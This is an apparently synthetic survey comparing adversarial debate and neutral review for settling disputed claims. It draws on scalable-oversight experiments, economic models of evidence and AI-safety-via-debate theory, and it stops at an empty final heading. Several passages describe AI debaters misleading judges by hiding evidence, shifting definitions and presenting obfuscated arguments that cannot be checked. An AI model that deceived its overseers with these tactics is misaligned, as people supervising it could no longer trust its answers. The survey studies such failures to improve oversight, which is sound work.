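# Adversarial Debate and Even-Handed Review as Ways to Test Disputed Empirical Claims

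## Two designs for testing a disputed claim

A disputed empirical claim is one that evidence could in principle settle but on which informed people still disagree, such as the claim that a factory has made a town ill or that a virus escaped from a laboratory. Two broad designs for testing such claims are adversarial debate and symmetric review. In adversarial debate, advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge decides after seeing the arguments. An advocate is a person or AI system assigned to win acceptance for one answer, or rewarded for doing so. The judge can be a person, a panel or an AI model. In symmetric review, one team with no stake in the outcome tests all the rival hypotheses by the same standard. Common-law trials resemble adversarial debate, while the investigating magistrates of inquisitorial courts come closer to symmetric review.

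Supporters of adversarial debate doubt that an investigator can be impartial. In the 1970s, some evaluators of school programmes held that no evaluator can be truly objective, so they had two teams argue opposite verdicts from the same evidence before a neutral referee. An advocate also has a motive to look for evidence against the other side. Critics of those hearings pointed to unequal teams, fallible judges and high cost. The argument for symmetric review is that advocates gain by leaving out whatever hurts their case. Many of the recent experiments come from scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

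### Five features that vary separately

The two designs differ in several respects at once, so a bare comparison between them cannot show which respect made the difference.

One difference between debate designs is who picks the side each debater defends. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human debaters a reading-comprehension question with two possible answers and assigned the sides at random, so one debater always had to defend the wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also ran versions in which an AI model argued for the answer it had chosen. Who picks matters because a well-informed adviser's choice is itself evidence, so a judge can do well by following it without understanding the argument.

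The reward for debaters can vary independently of the number of teams. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave their answer, so the debater with the false answer gained by misleading the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, kept two AI advisers with different starting answers but told both to look for the correct one. The advisers identify the premise or step on which they disagree, and each may then adopt the other's answer. Non-expert AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate. Both conditions had two advisers, so the result concerns the reward for winning and does not test a single even-handed team. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow their instructions. If both advisers settle on the same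 wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it.

Hearing two sides is also different from letting them rebut each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two with a condition they call double consultancy, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's case and the judge reads both. On questions about short stories that only the advisers could read, this closed most of the accuracy gap between a single adviser and full debate, so most of debate's advantage on that task came from hearing both sides and a smaller part from rebuttal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about code and logic puzzles. An opponent can ignore an awkward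 question raised in a written rebuttal, but neither experiment included cross-examination, in which one side questions the other directly and the answers count in the decision.

Finally, the two designs differ in who decides. Adversarial debate separates the judge from the advocates. In symmetric review, the people who gathered the evidence often weigh it as well, so an early mistake in the search can go uncorrected and affect the verdict.

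Several familiar procedures mix these features:

- A devil's advocate is someone whom a group appoints to argue against its favoured answer, whatever that person believes. The name comes from a Catholic office, established in 1587, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood.
- An adversarial collaboration is a joint study whose design researchers with opposing hypotheses agree on before anyone knows the results.
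- A court-appointed expert is a specialist whom the court selects, in place of one hired by a party.
- In consultancy, a single adviser argues one answer to the judge and nobody opposes it. The experimenter assigns the answer, usually the right one half the time.
- In open consultancy, the adviser argues the answer it produced or chose itself.
- In proposer-critic debate, one system offers an answer and a second assesses or attacks it before the judge. In the version of Elasky and colleagues the critic is free to agree.

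| Design | Who picks the side | Aim of the investigators | Teams searching | Who questions whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debate | Organiser, or the parties themselves | Win | Two | Each side challenges the other | Separate judge |
| Symmetric review | Nobody; no sides | Find the right answer | One | The team questions every hypothesis | The team, or the body it reports to |
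| Devil's advocate | The group | Expose weaknesses | One, with an internal opponent | The advocate questions the group | The group |
| Adversarial collaboration | Each researcher | Vindicate a hypothesis by an agreed test | Two, with one design | Each side vets the other's proposals in advance | Readers, by criteria set in advance |
| Court-appointed expert | Nobody; no sides | Inform the court | One | Court and both parties question the expert | Judge or jury |
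| Consultancy | Experimenter | Persuade | One | Judge questions adviser, in most versions | Judge |
| Open consultancy | Adviser | Persuade | One | Judge questions adviser, in some versions | Judge |
| Proposer-critic debate | Proposer; the critic then takes a stance | Persuade | Two | Each replies to the other | Judge |

### A worked example

An invented case shows where each design can go wrong. Doctors in a town record twice as many cases of an illness as they did five years ago. Either a factory is making people ill, or a better test is finding cases that doctors used to miss. Before looking at the evidence, an investigator considers the two explanations equally probable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1.

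The strength of each of the five pieces of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here, a ratio above 1 favours the factory explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours better testing.

- Cases cluster downwind of the factory (ratio 4).
- The rise began soon after the factory opened a new furnace (2).
- Towns that have the new test and no factory report a similar rise (1/3).
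- Hospital admissions for the illness have stayed flat (1/2).
- Blood samples from before the furnace opened, which a laboratory kept in a freezer, show nearly as many cases under the new test (1/4).

If the pieces are independent under each hypothesis, the ratios simply multiply:

odds for the factory = 1 × 4 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. Pieces of evidence must be independent to be multiplied into the odds separately. Two newspaper reports of the same clinic's figures are one piece of evidence, so multiplying both in counts it twice.

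A single team that reviews the case in perfect good faith but never learns of the freezer would arrive at odds of 4/3, or a probability of 57%. If better testing is the true explanation, the team leans towards the wrong one, and its neutrality does not prevent the error. An advocate for the factory would have had a strong motive to find the freezer samples, because they lower the probability from 57% to 25%.

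Suppose instead that the judge hears only the factory's accuser, who presents the cluster and the furnace. The odds are 4 × 2 = 8, a probability of 89%. A wary judge would lower that figure because the accuser chose the evidence, but would have to guess by how much.

With two advocates, the judge may see all five pieces and arrive at 25%. This depends on each advocate checking the other's claims. Suppose the factory's advocate tells the judge that flat hospital admissions would be nearly impossible if the factory were to blame, and so presents the ratio of 1/2 as 1/20. If nobody objects, the odds fall to 1/30 and the probability to 3%. The accuser has a strong motive to object, but also needs enough knowledge to see that 1/20 is far too low, and a turn to say so.

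Finally, suppose the true cause is one that neither side argues for, a new national rule that has led doctors to record this illness in patients who used to appear under another diagnosis. The 25% was a sound estimate given two options, but the true cause was not one of them. If all three explanations have equal prior weight, and the evidence as a whole is ten times as probable under the recording rule as under better testing, then the odds for the factory, better testing and the rule are 1/3 to 1 to 10, or about 3%, 9% and 88%. The factory's advocate would probably welcome any other culprit, but has no need to look for one when arguing for better testing can win a two-option dispute. A symmetric team loses nothing by adding a third hypothesis, but it still has to think of one, and applying an equal standard to the existing hypotheses doesn't help it do that.

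### Why consultancy is not symmetric review

An experiment on consultancy does not test symmetric review, even though consultancy has one adviser and symmetric review has one team. In the illness case, a consultant for the factory explanation leaves a trusting judge 89% confident in it. A consultant for better testing presents the other three pieces of evidence and leaves the judge 4% confident in the factory explanation. An experimenter who assigns the side by coin toss will get one of these figures or the other, whereas a debate that brings out all five pieces gives 25%, and so does a thorough even-handed review. Debate can therefore beat consultancy even if symmetric review does just as well as debate, or better.

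The best-known result in the field comes from that comparison. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies. In the consultancies, 52% of the errors came from debaters obscuring the relevant evidence. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that such a finding shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that, for this reason, consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

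Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of a problem in AI training. Developers commonly train AI models on human ratings of their answers, and if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the training rewards plausibility. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of these models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Consultancy therefore represents an unreliable adviser whom nobody checks fairly well, but it represents an impartial investigator poorly.

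In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so it is not forced to argue for a false one. Elasky and colleagues prefer it as a baseline for that reason. But the adviser still argues only one side, and when Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose, judges were as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. High accuracy under open consultancy can also come entirely from the adviser. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge who believes whatever answer the adviser picks. Because today's models are fairly truthful, this judge would score very well without providing any supervision. In their trial on school mathematics, one model chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

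Work on contested facts uses the same one-sided baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with a single AI consultant that argues an assigned position, cites sources and answers the judge's questions. None of the comparison conditions described here has one adviser set out the evidence for both answers by a common standard. Double consultancy comes closest because the judge sees both cases, but an advocate still presents each one.

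### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the right answer. Measuring it requires an answer key, which experimenters have but the parties to a real dispute do not. A judge who approves every proposed answer can also score well if most of them are correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore average the judge's performance on correct proposals with that on incorrect ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would replace accuracy, at least for training AI systems, with a measure of how much more an adviser gains by arguing the truth. They take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when an adviser argues for it, then subtract the same figure for the false answer. If better testing is the real cause in the illness case, the difference is only 0.08 under consultancy (96% against 89%) but 1.10 under debate (75% against 25%). The measure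 has no obvious use for symmetric review, where nobody argues for an answer.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgments prove right. Suppose again that better testing is the cause. The judge who accepted the 1/20 and said 3% now looks better than the one who said 25%, since both leaned the right way and the misled judge was surer. But across many disputes with the same evidence, the factory would be the cause in one out of four. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, a rule that gives honest reporting the best average score. Across those disputes, a judge who always says 25% averages −0.81 and one who always says 3% averages −1.27.

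Resistance to the judge's prior beliefs needs careful definition, because those beliefs should have some influence. A judge who starts at 90% for the factory and weighs all five pieces of evidence correctly should end at 75%, and one who starts at 10% should end near 4%, since the evidence divides the odds by three in both cases. Judges fail this test if they move less than the evidence warrants, or move only when the evidence is welcome. Experiments use coarser measures. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what judges believed before the session and counted how many were right before and after. Accuracy among human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy, which uses a single one-sided adviser. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve.

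The effort required includes the judge's time, the length of the arguments and the number of investigators. Michael and colleagues accounted for it by deducting 0.05 from the judge's score for every extra round. On their task, debates were 68% as long as consultancies. Elasky and colleagues found that the useful arrangement requiring the least effort was an answer, one independent critique and a verdict, which kept most of the benefit of a full debate.

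## Economic models of advocates and neutral investigators

The illness example assumed that the factory's advocate would look for the freezer samples and that the judge would make good use of whatever the two sides presented. Economists have worked out when such assumptions hold, mostly with courts in mind. In their models, each participant does whatever brings the highest expected return, given what the others do. Only some of the models include a neutral investigator, while others compare two opposed parties with a single interested party, much as most AI experiments do.

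### Parties that can hide evidence but not invent it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who know the facts and want to sway a decision. A party can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the judge can verify anything it presents.

Under these conditions, a shrewd judge may need only one party. Suppose a factory knows its emissions on a scale from 1 (clean) to 10 (filthy) and can either prove the figure or stay silent. If the judge took silence to mean an average factory, 5.5, every factory from 1 to 5 would do better to prove its figure. Only factories from 6 to 10 would then stay silent. Their average is 8, so those at 6 and 7 would also do better to prove their figures. The same reasoning repeats until only a factory at 10 has no reason to speak, so the judge learns the true figure even from a factory that would prefer to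 hide it.

This works only if the judge knows that the factory has the figure, knows which conclusion the factory wants, and infers the worst from its silence. A naive judge, who considers only what someone has presented, learns nothing from silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties is not generally enough to make up for the judge's naivety, because competitors may want to hide the same fact. Two contractors who blame each other for a collapsed wall both gain by hiding that they agreed to use cheap cement. Competition is enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants the judge to know it. Any fact that hurts one side then helps the other, which presents it, so even a naive judge sees the whole record.

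But the parties in this model already have the evidence. If only the accuser knew about the freezer, the samples would stay out of the record no matter how bitter the dispute was. The model also has no neutral investigator, so its result supports debate over consultancy but doesn't show how debate compares with symmetric review.

### What silence reveals

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) compares an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral arbitrator investigates and decides alone, with an adversarial one, in which the arbitrator hears two self-interested parties. Shin showed that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

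A simplified version with invented numbers shows how silence can produce this result. Suppose that either the factory or better testing is the cause, with equal probability. If the factory is guilty, its accuser finds proof 30% of the time. If it is innocent, the factory finds proof 70% of the time, because it keeps better records. Nobody can forge proof. Both sides are therefore silent in 70% of cases where the factory is guilty and 30% of cases where it is innocent, so silence from both makes guilt 70% probable. The judge should rule against the factory unless it proves its innocence. This rule gives the right answer whenever the factory is guilty and 70% of the time when it is innocent, or 85% of the time overall. Suppose instead that an arbitrator investigates alone and finds proof half the time, which is the average of the two parties' rates. The arbitrator has to guess in the remaining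 cases and is right 75% of the time overall.

In legal terms, the judge has placed the burden of proof on the better-informed party. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), a later version of Shin's paper, describes increasing marginal returns to a party's information but not to the arbitrator's. In the example, if the parties' chances of finding proof were 10% and 90%, the average would still be 50% and the lone arbitrator would still be right 75% of the time, but the adversarial judge would be right 95% of the time. When the parties are equally informed, both procedures are right 75% of the time.

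The advantage depends on the judge knowing who is better informed. A judge who wrongly puts the burden on the accuser is right only 65% of the time, which is worse than the lone arbitrator. The advantage also depends on the arbitrator having the average of the parties' information and not the sum. If the two searches succeed independently, a neutral team with access to both sides' sources would find proof 79% of the time and be right in about 90% of cases. Shin's result is therefore a reason to prefer advocates to an equally informed outsider, but not to a team that can see everything the advocates see.

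Silence also misleads when the true answer is not among those the judge considers. In the illness example, suppose the new recording rule has a prior probability of 20% and the other two causes have 40% each. If neither party would find any proof when the rule is the cause, silence makes the factory's guilt 47% probable instead of 70%, and the rule 33% probable. A judge who has never heard of the rule would still put the factory's guilt at 70%.

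In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) extended Shin's model by making the parties pay for their searches. In their main numerical example, a plaintiff presents evidence that would by itself make the claim 70% probable. There may be a decisive second piece of evidence, which the plaintiff would hide if it were unfavourable. If the judge knows that the defendant never searches, the probability falls to 54%. It is 61% if the defendant finds the second piece about half the time and still has no reply, because an opponent's silence supports a claim only to the extent that the opponent has looked for a rebuttal.

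### Why one investigator may search only one side

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models how to get people to look for evidence, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model. In the model, a decision maker chooses among two opposite changes and the status quo. A council, for example, might tighten a factory's emissions permit, loosen it or leave it alone. One search could find evidence that the emissions do harm, and another could find evidence that the present limits eliminate jobs for no benefit. If only one search succeeds, its evidence justifies the change it supports. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the council leaves the permit alone, as it does when both fail.

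The council cannot observe how hard anyone searches. It also cannot enforce a contract that pays for evidence, because a court could not verify what the investigator had found. It can therefore tie pay only to its own decision.

Let each search cost the investigator K and succeed with probability x, independently of the other. Suppose that one investigator receives a fee w if the council changes the permit in either direction and nothing otherwise. The expected returns are:

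search neither side: 0

search one side: xw − K

search both sides: 2x(1 − x)w − 2K

The term 2x(1 − x) is the probability that exactly one search succeeds. The investigator prefers two searches to one only if

x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

The extra search earns the investigator the fee when the first search has failed, but loses it when the first has succeeded. When x is 1/2 or more, the extra search loses the fee at least as often as it earns it, so no fee is large enough to motivate it. Setting different fees for the two changes, or paying something for the status quo, does not solve the problem.

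Now suppose that the council hires two advocates. One receives w only if the council tightens the permit, and the other only if it loosens it. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, so each will search if

x(1 − x)w ≥ K

At x = 0.4, the single investigator needs a fee of 12.5K and collects it 48% of the time, so the expected payment is 6K for work that costs 2K. Each advocate needs a fee of about 4.2K and collects it 24% of the time, so the expected payment to the pair is 2K. The difference shrinks when evidence is hard to find, and at x = 0.1 the expected payment is 2.25K to the single investigator and still 2K to the advocates. *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) describes a laboratory experiment that supports the basic mechanism. People with two conflicting tasks put effort into both less often than pairs in which each person had one task.

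The advocates' fee of K/[x(1 − x)], which leaves them no profit, agrees with the model as Beniers and colleagues restate it. They describe the single investigator's problem in words, so the inequality for that case is a derivation from the model's assumptions and not their formula. The version here is simpler in other ways:

- In the fuller model x is the product of two probabilities, that a good case for the change exists and that a search then finds the evidence.
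- The decision maker there also weighs the cost of different mistakes, which must be large enough to justify both searches.
- The investigator here commits to both searches in advance. One who sees the first result before starting the second search would never risk a success already in hand, so payment by decision could not secure a full search at any value of x.

The low cost of hiring advocates also depends on timing. Beniers and colleagues gave each advocate two periods in which to search. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless paid for that outcome too. But a fee for the status quo also rewards advocates who do nothing. Suppose that half of all causes have merit and that a search finds the evidence for a good cause 80% of the time, so that x is again 0.4 in the first period. By their formulas, each advocate then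 receives an expected 7.5K for searches that cost 1.6K on average. If the advocates search one after the other for a single period each, the decision maker can fit the second advocate's fees to what the first has found, and the surplus disappears. But the search is then less thorough or, if more periods are added, the decision is slower.

A more serious limitation for disputed facts is that the model concerns reasons for and against a change, and good reasons can exist on both sides, whereas rival explanations cannot both be true. If evidence were conclusive and existed only for the true explanation, the findings could never cancel out. A single investigator would then search both sides for a fee of K/x, at an expected cost of 2K, the same as for two advocates. The argument for advocates therefore applies to factual disputes only when the false explanation also has evidence in its favour.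 This is true in the illness case, because the cases cluster downwind of the factory whether or not the factory caused them.

The result also depends on tying pay to the decision rather than to accuracy or evidence. If the council could pay K/x for each finding, one investigator would search both sides for 2K, and using advocates would save nothing. Investigators who want to be right, or whose reputations will suffer if they turn out to be wrong, may not need the fee at all. *Partisan Advocates* concludes, however, that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones even where contracts can reward the information provided, probably because partisans already care which side wins and so need less money to start searching.

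### A biased jury and the price of evidence

In many disputes, each side can find favourable evidence if it looks through enough cases. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that sees statistical evidence the litigants have selected in this way. The jury is prejudiced before the trial and naively treats the evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

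The mechanism is that evidence costs less to produce for the side that the facts favour. Suppose that 80% of patient files point to the factory and 20% to better testing, and that reading a file costs each side c. The accuser reads 1.25 files on average to find a favourable one, while the factory's lawyer reads five. Suppose also that the accuser wins a share of a disputed sum V equal to the share of the files in evidence that point to the factory. If the accuser presents h files and the factory t, each side stops when one more file would bring in no more than it costs:

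accuser: V × t/(h + t)² = c/0.8

factory: V × h/(h + t)² = c/0.2

Together these give h/t = 4, so 80% of the files the jury sees point to the factory, which equals the true share. If V is 125c, the accuser presents 16 files and the factory presents 4.

A prejudiced jury reaches the same figure because the litigants adjust to it. If the jurors start as though they had already seen three files in the factory's favour, the factory presents one file instead of four and the jury still arrives at 80%. The adjustment no longer fully corrects the prejudice when it is so strong that the favoured side has no need to present evidence. If the jurors start as though they had seen six files in the factory's favour, the factory presents nothing and the jury ends at about 76%.

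Unequal resources are a bigger problem. If reading a file costs the accuser four times as much as it costs the factory, the two sides present equal numbers of files and the jury settles on 50%, with nothing in the procedure to alert it to the error.

Froeb and Kobayashi used full information, rather than a neutral investigator, as their benchmark. Their later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), compares the two regimes directly and finds that neither dominates the other. In its model, the adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, while the inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. A standard statistical comparison suggests why neither is always better. The midpoint between the highest and lowest of ten measurements has less than half the variance of their average if they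 are drawn from a uniform distribution, which has fixed limits, but nearly twice the variance if they are drawn from a bell curve, where occasional values lie far from the centre.

### Tullock's objection

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that adversarial trials waste effort. In *Law and Economics*, a collection of his legal writings, he favored the Napoleonic system of continental Europe, in which the court leads the inquiry, over the common law. He compared litigants to firms that lobby for a privilege. Each spends money to cancel out the other's spending, and much of the money pays for attempts by the side in the wrong to mislead the court.

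The patient files example supports both complaints. Each side reads 20 files, so together they spend 32% of the disputed sum, and the side that the facts count against spends half of that. If the disputed sum doubles, so does the spending, but the jury's estimate stays the same. A neutral clerk who read 20 files at random would spend half as much as the two sides do when they read 20 each, and would get an estimate with a standard error of about nine percentage points.

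But some of the disfavoured side's spending is useful. Without the factory's four files, the naive jury would have seen only the accuser's selection and concluded that every file pointed to the factory. The neutral clerk also needs an incentive to read the files, and in the Dewatripont-Tirole model the single investigator at x = 0.4 costs three times as much as two advocates. That comparison only partly answers Tullock, because it counts the fees a decision maker must pay, while he objects to how much litigants choose to spend when the stakes are high.

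Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, disagree with him on cost. In their model, any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial procedure. But they do not conclude that it is always better, because private wealth limits what the parties can spend on investigation. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the state controls all of that spending, and this may be preferable when the adversarial procedure would produce poor justice and large inequalities. Parisi, in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the choice as a matter of degree and looks for the mix of party-led and court-led investigation that best balances accuracy against expense. In these models, waste is a weaker objection to the adversarial procedure than the parties' unequal resources, which can change the verdict.

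### Forged evidence and hostile questioning

The four main models assume that nobody can forge evidence, and most also assume that the judge knows what each piece of evidence means. In the illness case, the advocate presented a likelihood ratio of 1/2 as 1/20 without forging or hiding anything. These models do not account for that kind of distortion.

Later models allow forgery, which does not always favour the neutral investigator. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, considers evidence whose production cost depends on how a party has behaved. Evidence that a guilty party could fake may still be useful if faking it costs more than producing it honestly. He argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when available. But the aim in his model is to deter bad conduct, and finding the truth plays no direct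 part.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) models a firm whose managers can fabricate data by diverting staff from productive work. Hearing managers with opposed interests in public, one after the other, is the only way to consult them that is efficient, collusion-proof and minimal. The firm does not have to promise rewards in advance or employ a go-between. The order probably matters because a manager who has heard a false report can answer it with true data, which take fewer resources to produce. If fabrication takes few resources, the firm may end up with two contradictory reports.

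Fluet and Lanzi found that the right to attack an opponent's case can make decisions worse. In their model, when a plaintiff presents favourable evidence, the defendant can ask questions to persuade the judge that the plaintiff is hiding something. The questions are informative but imperfect, so some honest plaintiffs fail and some dishonest ones pass. The defendant chooses questions that plaintiffs will fail as often as possible, provided that a failure is still just enough to convince the judge. If questioning did not affect how hard each side searched for evidence, it would shift some wrong verdicts from the plaintiff's favour to the defendant's without changing the total number of errors. But both sides search less, because the defendant can now win by questioning instead of finding evidence, and the plaintiff is less likely to win with whatever a search turns up.

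Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions, limits the damage. The table gives results for one set of invented parameters. A judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Dishonest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Correct decisions |
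|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

With a different kind of question, one that more often makes a plaintiff look dishonest, cross-examination alone gives 71.7% and adding redirect gives 76.0%. Both are below the 76.8% without questioning, so even the full procedure does not always help.

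Fluet and Lanzi compare adversarial procedures but do not model a neutral team. With the parameters in the table, a neutral team that found the evidence 85.6% of the time, as the plaintiff does without questioning, would decide correctly in 80% of cases, more than under any of the three procedures. The Dewatripont-Tirole model gives a reason to doubt that such a team would search as hard as the plaintiff. But advocates could gather the evidence and leave the questioning to a neutral party, because cross-examination followed by redirect has the same outcome as questioning by a judge who can ask the same questions.

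## Mathematical models of debate between AI systems

The economic models concern whether interested parties will find and disclose evidence. Researchers in AI safety have modelled a different problem, in which the question is too hard for the judge to answer even with all the evidence. In their models, two debaters have great computing power and the judge has very little. The researchers then work out which questions the judge can still answer correctly.

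### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, play a game in front of a human judge:

1. Both see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
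4. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so one gains exactly what the other loses.

Once the debaters are trained, a user can take an answer without running the debate. The debaters, Alice and Bob, choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Many later experiments, including one by Michael and colleagues, assign the answers instead.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues do not prove the claim. They say it may hold in some settings and not in others, and that experiments are the only way to find out.

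Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images, but could identify only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The liar had to name a digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

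The two tasks differ slightly because the judge compared two digits in the debate but chose among ten when working alone, although the liar won if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. The experiment also did not include a neutral helper who reveals the six most informative pixels, which would have been the closest equivalent to symmetric review.

### How one line of argument can settle a question

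The full case for an answer is a tree. Each claim has several possible objections, each objection has several possible replies, and the whole tree is usually too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single branch. If Alice makes the strongest objection and Bob can answer it, the judge has some reason to think that the weaker objections would have failed too.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Alice must then divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob says which half is wrong.

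| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the one above it, and finally that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but when a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that make it up must also be wrong. If Alice had said six, both counts would have been right at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing something true. A range of about a billion numbers can be halved down to a single number in 30 steps, so the judge checks only 30 additions and one number.

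Complexity theory makes this more general. It classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, and computer scientists usually treat polynomial work as feasible. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H and let the debaters compute without limit. The problems that H can then decide about a question q depend on who speaks:

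judge alone: H(q)

one party presents a proof x: there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts

a claim x and a reply y: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

The first line gives the class P, the problems the judge can solve unaided. The second gives NP, the problems whose positive answers have a proof short enough for the judge to check. With up to a polynomial number of turns, the class grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE also includes counting the primes in an exponentially large range and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

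According to the theorem, the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly. The baselines for debate are a judge working alone and a judge who hears one party's proof. The second baseline is more favorable to the judge than consultancy, because the judge accepts only what it has checked.

### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the debate game with people (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). The team wanted rules that would let non-expert judges get correct answers from experts, and many of the debates concerned physics problems. In free-form debates, the dishonest side often won by avoiding a precise answer, so the team made the debaters choose one explicit claim to focus on in each round.

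That exposed a further weakness. Statements were short, so the dishonest debater could leave a term vague and later give it whichever meaning suited the point under attack. Suppose Alice says there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is defensible alone, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

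The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice that has not seen the later part of the debate and quote the answer to the judge. Here he would ask separate copies whether each range includes 5. If both ranges do, the counts cannot be added. If only the first does, the second range contains one prime and Alice's count of two is false. If the copies disagree with each other, Bob can quote the contradiction to the judge. Alice therefore has to settle the details before she knows what Bob will attack. The rule suits AI systems better than human witnesses because AI systems can be copied.

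Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that it lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that cross-examination did not help with. A dishonest debater can present an argument so long that neither side knows which step is false, though the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong.

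For example, take a 600-digit number N that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and says that each contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but to find the false claim he would have to make progress on factorising N, and if he guesses he will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Alice does not know which claim is false either. A judge who could run the quick test would reject her answer at once, so the example represents questions where the judge cannot check Bob's reason for disbelieving Alice.

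Changing the rules for the judge does not solve the problem. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, Alice wins with this one. If the judge rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists there must be a mistake somewhere, honest debaters can no longer win with long, correct arguments. The central claim of the 2018 proposal fails in such cases because the lie is easy to tell but too hard for anyone to refute.

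### Doubly-efficient debate

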